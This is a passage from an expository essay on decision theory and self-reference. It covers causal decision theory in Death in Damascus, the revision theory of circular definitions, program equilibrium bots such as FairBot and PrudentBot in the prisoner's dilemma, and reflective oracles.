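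The claim that these probabilities make no difference is true in Newcomb's problem, where CDT recommends taking both boxes at every probability. In Death in Damascus, though, CDT's answer depends on p. The ban prevents the reversals by removing p, but it also prevents the agent from using her knowledge that Death has predicted her correctly. She can't turn this knowledge into a probability that he is in Aleppo, because that would also be the probability that she will go there.

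A weaker rule would let the agent have such probabilities but ignore them when comparing her options. FDT's formula has this effect, since it gives the same answer in Newcomb's problem whatever the agent expects to do. CDT can't adopt the rule in Death in Damascus unless the probability of Death's location comes from some other source.

### Spohn's reflexive decision theory

Spohn later developed reflexive decision theory, which keeps the ban but explains how an agent can reason about her own decisions. A standard decision tree has nodes for chance events and nodes for the agent's acts. Reflexive decision theory adds nodes for decision situations that the agent may be in now or later. Each situation is a decision tree together with probabilities and utilities, so one tree can contain others. An agent can then predict a future act by predicting which situation she will be in and working out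 what would be rational there, as in the example of the shorts.

The extra nodes also allow a decision situation to have effects other than the act it leads to. In Newcomb's problem, the state of mind that leads the agent to take one box may also lead the predictor to fill box B. In a 2012 paper, Spohn argues that if her decision influences the prediction in this way, a causal decision theorist should decide to take one box and simply carry out that decision when she reaches the boxes.

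Critics object that the agent can't make her decision in advance. When she reaches the boxes, she still has to decide whether to follow her earlier plan, and taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle raises the same difficulty. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day. She will receive the money before the afternoon and may keep it even if she doesn't drink, so by then she will have no reason to drink. If she knows this at midnight, it is hard to see how she can intend to drink.

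A program can easily commit itself by storing an early decision and checking for it before calculating a new one. People often stick to plans they no longer feel like following, though they also break promises. The toxin puzzle may also rest on incompatible assumptions. A machine that reads a person's intentions at midnight is useful only if the intention largely settles what they will do, but the argument against drinking works only if they are still completely free to choose in the afternoon.

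Spohn's one-boxer is like the agent whose programmer installs a policy before the predictor arrives. CDT already favours one-boxing in that case, so his argument depends on whether ordinary agents are in the same position.

### Circular definitions as rules for revising a guess

The revision theory of circular definitions accepts a circular definition as legitimate and studies what happens when someone applies it repeatedly, whereas the approaches above try to remove the circularity or find a point where it does no harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta devised the theory independently, and it first appeared in print in 1982. Gupta and Nuel Belnap extended it to circular definitions in general in a 1993 book.

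Bruni's paper on circular definitions explains the idea with a ruler. To check whether the edge of a table is one metre long, we lay a metre ruler against it. This follows a circular definition, in which an object measures one metre if and only if something else measures one metre and has the same length as the object. We start from the hypothesis that the ruler measures one metre and, if the lengths match, conclude that the edge does too. A different hypothesis might lead to a different conclusion. The definition tells us how to get from one hypothesis to the next, but not outright which things measure one metre.

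Gupta's *Finite Circular Definitions* states the rule exactly. Let G be the new term and let A(x, G) be the condition that defines it. A hypothesis h is any set of things to which G might apply. The revised hypothesis δ(h) is the set of all x that satisfy A(x, G) when we interpret G as applying to exactly the members of h. We then revise δ(h) in the same way, and so on. A hypothesis is reflexive if revising it one or more times produces it again. A definition is finite if, however we interpret its other terms, every starting hypothesis leads to a reflexive one within some fixed number of revisions. A statement follows from a finite definition if it is true under every reflexive hypothesis.

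One of Gupta's examples works like a club's membership rules for two candidates, Ann and Ben. Ann is a member if and only if at least one of them is a member, and Ben is a member if and only if neither is. If we guess that the club is empty, the rules make Ben the only member. Revising that guess makes Ann the only member, and further revisions change nothing. Every other initial guess makes Ann the only member in one step. So the definition implies that Ann is a member and Ben isn't. Gupta notes that a least-fixed-point method in the style of Kripke's theory of truth leaves both claims undecided.

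### Defining "the rational act" in terms of itself

We can now give a circular definition of rational choice:

an act is rational ≡ it has the highest expected utility, by CDT's calculation, for an agent who is certain that she will do the rational act

To apply it, we guess which act is rational, give the agent the beliefs that go with this guess, and calculate which act is then best. The table shows the results for three problems.

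| Problem | First guess | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| $5 bill or $10 bill | take the $5 | take the $10, take the $10, … |
| | take the $10 | take the $10, take the $10, … |
| Death in Damascus | stay | go, stay, go, … |
| | go | stay, go, stay, … |
| Two closed boxes | open the left | open the left, open the left, … |
| | open the right | open the right, open the right, … |

With the two bills, the agent's best choice is the $10 whatever it guesses it will do, because its guess doesn't change what either bill is worth. The definition therefore implies that taking the $10 is rational. The agent in the five-and-ten problem, which could prove that the $10 would earn nothing, went wrong because a belief about its own act changed the value it gave to the bill.

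In Death in Damascus, both guesses keep recurring, so the definition doesn't imply that staying is rational or that going is. It does imply that exactly one of them is, since that is true at every stage. The definition doesn't settle the problem with the closed boxes either, because revising each guess gives the same guess again. The least-fixed-point method would give "no value" in both problems, but the revisions show that the equation has no stable answer in Death in Damascus and two in the problem with the closed boxes.

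Knowing this isn't enough for the agent to decide what to do. Both boxes are stable choices, though one holds $100 and the other $1. And if Death is coming tomorrow, she can't keep revising her guess forever. If guesses may be probabilities, p = 0.45 is a stable guess in Death in Damascus, but then we have to ask again what she should do once she reaches it.

The results also depend on which decision theory supplies the defining condition. In Newcomb's problem, the definition above leads to two-boxing from either starting guess. If we replace CDT's calculation with FDT's, the first revision gives one-boxing whatever the starting guess. Revision theory makes both definitions usable but gives no reason to prefer either.

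### Games with more than one player

Most work that applies revision theory to rational choice concerns games, where each player's best act depends on what the others do. *Course notes on finite games and rational choice* (Bruni 2018) starts with two employees, Alice and Bob, whose job is to "like" or "dislike" websites. Their company pays them more if they make the same choice. Each employee's rational act is the best reply to the other's rational act, so neither can be worked out first.

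A hypothesis is now a pair of acts, one for each player, and a revision replaces each act with the best reply to the other. If the hypothesis is that Alice and Bob should both like a website, or that both should dislike it, revision leaves the hypothesis unchanged. If the hypothesis is that Alice should like it and Bob should dislike it, revision switches both acts, so Alice should now dislike it and Bob should like it. The next revision switches them back, and the cycle never ends. This happens because both players revise at the same time. If only Alice revised, they would agree after one step.

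There are finitely many pairs of acts, so every series of revisions eventually returns to an earlier pair and repeats. Gupta showed that, in games where each player always has exactly one best reply, the pairs that revise to themselves are the Nash equilibria, the combinations of acts from which no player would gain by changing her own act alone. He thus derived a concept game theorists had long used from a circular definition of rational choice.

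The method is harder to apply if a player has two equally good replies, because the revision rule doesn't choose between them. Bruni and Sillari (2018), in *A rational way of playing*, extend it to such games with an idea from the economist Reinhard Selten. Suppose Alice earns the same from two acts if Bob does what she expects, but more from one of them if his hand slips and he does something else. If she allows even a tiny probability of a slip, she should choose that act. Equilibria that pass this test are called trembling-hand perfect. Bruni and Sillari prove that in two-player games these equilibria correspond exactly to a property of the revision process. They then rank players' expectations by priority, which makes the method fully general.

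Chapuis had hoped to do without such mistakes. *An Application of Circular Definitions* discusses the prisoner's dilemma, the surprise exam and Newcomb's problem. In it, Chapuis objects to solutions that restrict how rational the players are or how much they know about each other. Many game theorists assume a small chance of irrational play, while Cristina Bicchieri weakens the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. Chapuis replies that an analysis without mistakes is more general, since anyone who wants to include them can add their probabilities to the game. Gupta says that Chapuis's theories of rational choice improve on earlier ones in important respects. Bruni and Sillari's extension handles games with ties, but it relies on the kind of idea Chapuis wanted to avoid.

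### Criticisms of revision theory

Some objections concern definitions that take infinitely many revisions. Suppose a rule adds the next whole number to a set each time we apply it, and empties the set once every number is in it. If we start from the empty set, each number enters after enough revisions, but some number is still missing after any finite number of revisions. The versions of revision theory that Gupta prefers therefore accept "0 is in the set", "1 is in the set" and so on for every whole number, along with "some whole number is not in the set". No finite group of these statements is contradictory, but many philosophers consider it a serious defect to accept them all. Others have proposed versions that avoid this by limiting the number of extra revisions.

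Gupta also proves that no general method can determine whether a circular definition is finite, even if it defines a single property in the language of arithmetic. Neither difficulty affects a choice from a short list of acts when each guess yields exactly one act, because the revisions must start repeating within as many steps as there are acts.

A more basic doubt is whether rational choice is circular at all. Bruni is confident that people use circular procedures when they measure tables, but he says the circularity of truth and rationality might be a side effect of how logicians have chosen to formalize those concepts. Gaifman, who bans circular reasons, would agree about rationality. A supporter of revision theory can answer that Alice can't work out what to do without considering what Bob will do, and that Bob is in the same position. This gives the circular definition a basis in the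 players' situation, but a lone agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill doesn't need one.

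## What happens when two procedures each depend on the other's output?

Alice and Bob, the employees who are paid more if they agree, each needed to know the other's choice before making their own. Two computer programs can depend on each other more directly, because each can run the other or reason about its source code. Game theorists study such programs in the prisoner's dilemma.

Two players who care only about their own money each choose once between taking $1 and giving the other player $3. Giving is called cooperating, and taking is called defecting. The table lists the first player's payoff and then the second's.

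| | second cooperates | second defects |
|---|---|---|
| first cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| first defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns $1 more whatever the other player does. If both players reason this way, they get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each.

Now suppose that each player submits a program to choose for her. Each program receives the other's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could earn more by changing only her own. Two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium. Some pairs that cooperate are too, but they must be written so that neither waits forever for the other's output.

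### Simulation without a base case

A player who wants to reward cooperation might submit a program that runs the opponent's program and copies its action:

```
def copier(other):
    return other(copier)
```

Here `other` stands for the opponent's program. The copier cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. But if both players submit the copier, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. The recursion has no base case, so neither program returns an answer.

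The equations for the two programs don't determine an answer either. If a and b are their actions, with 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, then a = b and b = a. Both programs could cooperate or both could defect, just as the Truth Teller could be true or false. If the second program instead does the opposite of the first, then b = 1 − a, and no pair of actions satisfies both equations. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, mention an earlier proposal to have programs look for such fixed points directly, but object that it doesn't give an algorithm, because many interesting cases have several fixed points or none.

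### Comparing texts

Tennenholtz's solution compares the texts of the two programs without running the opponent's. It cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets $3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other program defects, so the deviating player gets at most $1. Two copies of this program are therefore a program equilibrium.

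The program can get its own text by quining, and the comparison always finishes. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program like this in the 1980s, and later authors call it CliqueBot.

Tennenholtz proves that the same method can support many other agreements. Suppose the two players want the first to cooperate always and the second to cooperate 60% of the time. The first then expects $1.80 and the second $3.40. Each program can play its part if the texts match and defect if they don't. A player who deviates gets at most $1, so this lopsided agreement is also an equilibrium. In general, players can reach any payoffs that independent, possibly random, choices would produce, provided each player gets at least as much as she could secure if the others tried to minimize her payoff.

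However, the players have to agree on the exact text in advance. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two copies defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. An extra space would have the same effect.

A looser comparison, such as checking the opponent's text for certain words, fails when an opponent includes those words and still defects. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld says he thinks the winner of an early tournament did this. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that analysing code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top programs ignored their opponents' code.

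### A random base case

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to simulation and added a base case that applies at random. His program, the grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise runs the opponent and copies it. With a probability of 0.1, it looks like this:

```
def grounded(other):
    if random() < 0.1:
        return "cooperate"
    return other(grounded)
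```

The instruction `random()` returns a number between 0 and 1. Suppose both players submit this program, and the first one draws 0.73. It runs the second program, which draws 0.41 and runs the first program again. This time the first program draws 0.06, so it returns "cooperate". The second program copies that answer, and the original call copies it in turn. Every run that ends returns "cooperate", because the last call cooperates and all the earlier ones copy it.

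Each call has a 10% chance of being the last. The chance that a run takes more than n calls is 0.9^n, which is about 35% for 10 calls and less than 1% for 44. This chance approaches 0 as n increases, so the program halts with probability 1, although an endless run is still conceivable. A run takes 10 calls on average, counting the original one. The recursion theorem doesn't cover this program, because nothing gets smaller from one call to the next.

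We can also see the effect of the base case in the equations. Let a and b now be the probabilities that the two copies cooperate. Then

a = 0.1 + 0.9b

b = 0.1 + 0.9a

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = 0.19 + 0.81a, so a = 1 and b = 1. Without the base case, both equations reduce to a = b, which any shared value satisfies. If the program defected outright 10% of the time instead, the equations would be a = 0.9b and b = 0.9a, and both copies would always defect. The base case determines the result of every run, even though it applies to only one call in ten.

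To check that two grounded FairBots are in equilibrium, suppose one player replaces hers with a program that cooperates with probability q. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9q. The player who switched expects $3 times that probability, plus $1 times her own probability of defecting:

3 × (0.1 + 0.9q) + (1 − q) = 1.3 + 1.7q

The payoff is largest when q = 1, where it equals $3, so she can't gain by switching. If we replace 0.1 with ε, the payoff rises with q as long as ε is below 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit.

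Because of the random base case, a program that always defects gets $1.30 on average against the grounded FairBot, which gets only $0.90. With a smaller ε, FairBot loses less but runs more slowly. Two copies of FairBot always cooperate with each other, but with ε = 0.001 they need 1,000 calls on average to reach that result.

### Three or more players

If each program has to simulate two opponents, a small random base case no longer guarantees that it halts. Suppose three copies each cooperate outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise run both of the others. Each call then produces 1.8 new calls on average, and the number of unfinished simulations tends to grow. Let s be the probability that a call eventually finishes. Either it stops at once, or both of the calls it makes have to finish, so

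s = 0.1 + 0.9s²

This equation has two solutions, 1/9 and 1. To find the right one, we can start from 0 and apply the rule repeatedly, as in the construction of a least fixed point. This gives 0.1, the probability of finishing within one level of calls, then 0.109, the probability of finishing within two, and so on. These probabilities approach 1/9, so the program runs forever with probability 8/9.

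Each program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, which would make the program halt. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a game in which simulating one opponent doesn't provide enough information. Players 2 and 3 are both tempted to defect, and player 1 has to punish the right one to deter them. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected first or been punishing player 3 for a defection in an earlier simulation.

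One solution lets all the programs read the same list of random numbers. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so each program acts as if two rounds had already been played. It computes what happened in those rounds by running all the programs on shortened lists. Programs that receive the list beginning 0.35, 0.04 have one earlier round to compute, so they delete 0.35 and run all the programs on the rest. Programs that receive the list beginning 0.04 have no earlier rounds to compute, so they act at once. Once the random numbers are fixed, the number of earlier rounds is an ordinary decreasing measure, because it falls with each nested call.

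Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this kind can reach any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than the other players could limit her to. If each program's random numbers are private, simulation can still solve the game with players 2 and 3. But in some other games, simulation-based programs cannot reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's text comparison allows.

### Proof in place of simulation

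A program can also avoid the loop by searching for a proof about its opponent instead of running it. The proof-based FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about these programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though they seem to have the same difficulty as two copiers, since each needs to establish what the other will do. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft. Barasz and colleagues give a proof that also works if the two FairBots have different texts. Let A be the sentence "the first program cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second program cooperates with the first".

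1. If A has a proof, the second program finds it and cooperates, so B is true. Similarly, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. Suppose "A and B" has a proof. Then A and B each have a proof.
3. By step 1, B and A are both true.
4. This reasoning uses only the text of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can carry it out. It therefore proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B."
5. By Löb's theorem, which turns a proof of "if S is provable, then S" into a proof of S, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

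Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates. Neither has to wait for the other to finish running, because the proof is about their source code. Both players get $3 as a result of the same theorem that led the five-and-ten agent to take the smaller bill.

Two FairBots cooperate, rather than both failing to find a proof and defecting, because they search for proofs of cooperation. Suppose a program instead defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two such programs defect against each other, by the same argument as above with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Filan compares this to choosing between a good and a bad self-fulfilling prophecy.

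*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows what happens when these two kinds of program meet, using a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and any proof in the system into another proof of the same length. So if both programs have the same limit on their proof searches, they must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the other program cooperates. FairBot's owner gets $4 and the other player gets nothing.

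A FairBot that searches through proofs of every length never finishes if there is no proof to find. A programmer therefore has to limit the length of the proofs it searches, and the program defects if it finds none within that limit. Two FairBots still cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. Both programs defect if the limits are too low.

A related program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates." This is easy to prove against an exact copy, because both halves of the conditional describe the same program on the same input. If the program finds a proof, it cooperates. The first half of the conditional is then true, so the opponent must cooperate as well.

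### Can the different methods cooperate with each other?

If one player submits the proof-based FairBot and the other submits the grounded FairBot, both cooperate. Oesterheld derives this from Löb's theorem. If there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates, the proof-based program finds it and cooperates. The grounded program either cooperates outright or copies the proof-based program, so it then cooperates too. This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem Peano arithmetic proves that the grounded program cooperates.

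The text-comparing program defects against both of them. The grounded FairBot then cooperates only 10% of the time, and the proof-based FairBot never does.

A program can simulate any opponent it can run, even one whose workings nobody understands, while proving what an opponent will do may be impossible if the opponent is, for example, a large neural network. But a proof about two copies of FairBot has a fixed length, whereas simulation takes longer as the chance of cooperating outright gets smaller.

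### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets $3 when it could have had $4. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra dollar without losing FairBot's cooperation. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds proofs of two statements:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

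CooperateBot meets the first condition but cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot defects against DefectBot, and an argument like the one for two FairBots shows that PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. Two PrudentBots also cooperate.

Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot takes a stronger system than Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects because Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that there is no such proof requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. PrudentBot therefore adds this assumption as an axiom when it checks the second condition.

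The table shows what each program does against four opponents. "Reformatted copy" means a copy with irrelevant changes to its text.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | exact copy | reformatted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | cooperates | defects | never halts | never halts |
| Text comparison | defects | defects | cooperates | defects |
| Grounded FairBot | cooperates | cooperates 10% of the time | cooperates | cooperates |
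| Proof-based FairBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

People disagree about whether a program should exploit CooperateBot. Filan finds it sad to cooperate with something that would cooperate anyway, and Oesterheld agrees that nobody should want to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. But Oesterheld also describes an opponent who chooses at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. If the two are equally likely, a player whose program defects against CooperateBot gains $1 half the time and loses $3 the other half. The best action against CooperateBot therefore depends on who might be simulating the encounter.

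### Partial knowledge of the opponent

Programs may also have to act without seeing each other's complete text. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* gives each program a probability for each possible opponent. One version of FairBot adds up the probabilities of the opponents that it can prove would cooperate if they were told exactly which program it was, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 60%, it would cooperate if given a 70% probability of facing FairBot and a 30% probability of facing DefectBot, and it would lose if the opponent was DefectBot.

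The paper also proves that some kinds of information don't help. Suppose each player could always switch to a program that takes any action she likes, without changing what the other program learns about her. Then equilibria without randomisation can only produce the outcomes they produce in the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. For a program to reward cooperation, its information has to depend on what the opponent will do. In the paper's experiments, programs cooperated more as they learned more about each other.

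### Reflective oracles

None of these programs can predict every opponent. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs and each predicts the other correctly, their choices would have to both match and differ, which is impossible.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction with an imaginary device that sometimes answers at random. Programs may toss coins and consult this device, which they call a reflective oracle. A program sends it the text of some program M and a number p, which amounts to asking "Is the probability that M returns 1 greater than p?" M may itself consult the oracle. If M always returns 0 or 1, the oracle has to follow these rules:

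- If the probability is greater than p, the answer is always yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the answer is always no.
- If the probability equals p, the answer may be yes or no, with any chance of each.

We can test these rules on a program M written to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. M queries the oracle on whether M's probability of returning 1 is greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, M returns 1 with probability 1 − r.

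If 1 − r were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes. Then r would be 1 and M would never return 1, which is a contradiction. If 1 − r were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and M would always return 1, which is also a contradiction. So r must be 1/2. M then returns 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

If M queries the oracle about 0.7 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning gives r = 0.3, and M returns 1 with probability 0.7. M can't exploit the oracle's random answers because each query returns only an answer, not the probability of that answer.

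A program that does what the oracle predicts, returning 1 for yes and 0 for no, is like the Truth Teller. If it asks whether its probability of returning 1 is above 1/2, the oracle may always answer yes, always answer no, or answer yes half the time, and in each case the program's behaviour matches the oracle's answers. So there is more than one reflective oracle, and the rules don't single out one of them. Two copiers that used an oracle instead of simulation would both halt, but whether they cooperated would depend on which oracle they had.

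### Why a reflective oracle exists

The rules have to hold for every program at once, including long chains of programs that make queries about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that this is possible.

The program M, which does the opposite of its prediction, shows how the theorem works. We guess a chance r that the oracle answers yes, work out what M would do, and find which chances the rules would then allow. If r is less than 1/2, M returns 1 more than half the time, so the only allowed chance is 1. If r is greater than 1/2, the only allowed chance is 0. If r is exactly 1/2, the rules allow every chance from 0 to 1. A fixed point is a guess that is among the chances it allows, and here that is 1/2.

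The third rule allows random answers to ties, so the revision at r = 1/2 can be 1/2, which gives a fixed point. Without this rule, the revisions would jump from 1 to 0 at r = 1/2, and there would be no fixed point.

For the general proof, a guess contains one number for every possible query and one for every program. The number for a query is the chance that the oracle answers yes, and the number for a program is its chance of returning 1. We revise the numbers for queries by the oracle's rules. To revise the number for a program, we look only at its next step:

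- If the program has just returned an answer, the number is 1 or 0.
- If it tosses a coin, the number is the average for the two ways it might continue, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- If it consults the oracle, the number is a similar average, weighted by the guessed chance of each answer.
- If it takes any other step, the number is the one for the program as it stands after that step.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point if three conditions hold. First, the set of guesses must be closed, bounded and without gaps, which it is because every number lies between 0 and 1. Second, each guess must have at least one allowed revision, and any average of two allowed revisions must also be allowed. Third, if a sequence of guesses and a matching sequence of allowed revisions each approach a limit, the second limit must be an allowed revision of the first. There are infinitely many programs,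 so the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem.

Kakutani's theorem proves that a fixed point exists but, unlike the least-fixed-point theorem, gives no step-by-step way to find it. For the program that does the opposite, the fixed point is 1/2, but if we start with any other guess and revise it repeatedly, we alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

### From oracles to Nash equilibrium

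An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. Suppose its utilities lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program E that works out the utilities u₀ and u₁ of actions 0 and 1, and returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. That probability is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better on average. The agent asks the oracle whether it is greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no.

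E may have to run a model of the world that contains other agents of the same kind. This doesn't cause a loop, because each of those agents makes a single query and then acts.

In matching pennies, let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player's query amounts to checking whether b is greater than 1/2, and the second player's to checking whether a is less than 1/2. If b were greater than 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and b would be 0, a contradiction. The other cases where a or b differs from 1/2 also lead to contradictions, so a = b = 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

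Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general case. If several of these agents play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their queries follow the rules, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. The players' random choices come from the oracle's random answers, much as a coin settled the choice in Death in Damascus.

These agents follow CDT, since each compares its actions while holding the others' choices fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is $1 better whatever the other player does, so each agent's query has only one correct answer and both defect, even if they are exact copies. A reflective oracle gives each agent consistent beliefs about the other, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should treat a copy's choice as fixed.

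### The price in computability

No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, even if it can toss coins. If one could, a second program could read its code, estimate how likely it was to answer yes to a particular question about the second program's output, and output the opposite of the likelier answer. The second program's output would then be definite, so the oracle's rules would require a correct answer every time, but the likelier answer would be wrong.

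Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, however. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines this to mean that a program can produce approximations that get arbitrarily close to the right value, without ever showing how close they are. An approximation to an oracle's answer may change many times, unlike those to a recursive function, and nobody can be sure that it has settled.

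Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. In a long game, a player can learn to predict the others if her initial beliefs give some positive probability to the strategies they actually use. But the others' best strategies depend on their beliefs about her, so the players need a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Before reflective oracles, only small sets were known to work, and several impossibility results suggested that large ones might not exist.

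The new set contains every computable strategy and the best responses to all reasonable beliefs about the set. If the players know the rules of a repeated game, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in the sense that no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. If they don't know the rules, they can reach a similar result if each player picks a hypothesis at random, with the probability she assigns to it, and acts for a while as if it were true. All these strategies are limit-computable.

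The same method lets an agent form beliefs about its future actions that are consistent with what it will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that Self-AIXI, an earlier design for a self-predicting agent, keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world. Such an agent doesn't treat itself as part of its environment, so learning what it will do gives it no evidence about what a copy elsewhere will do.
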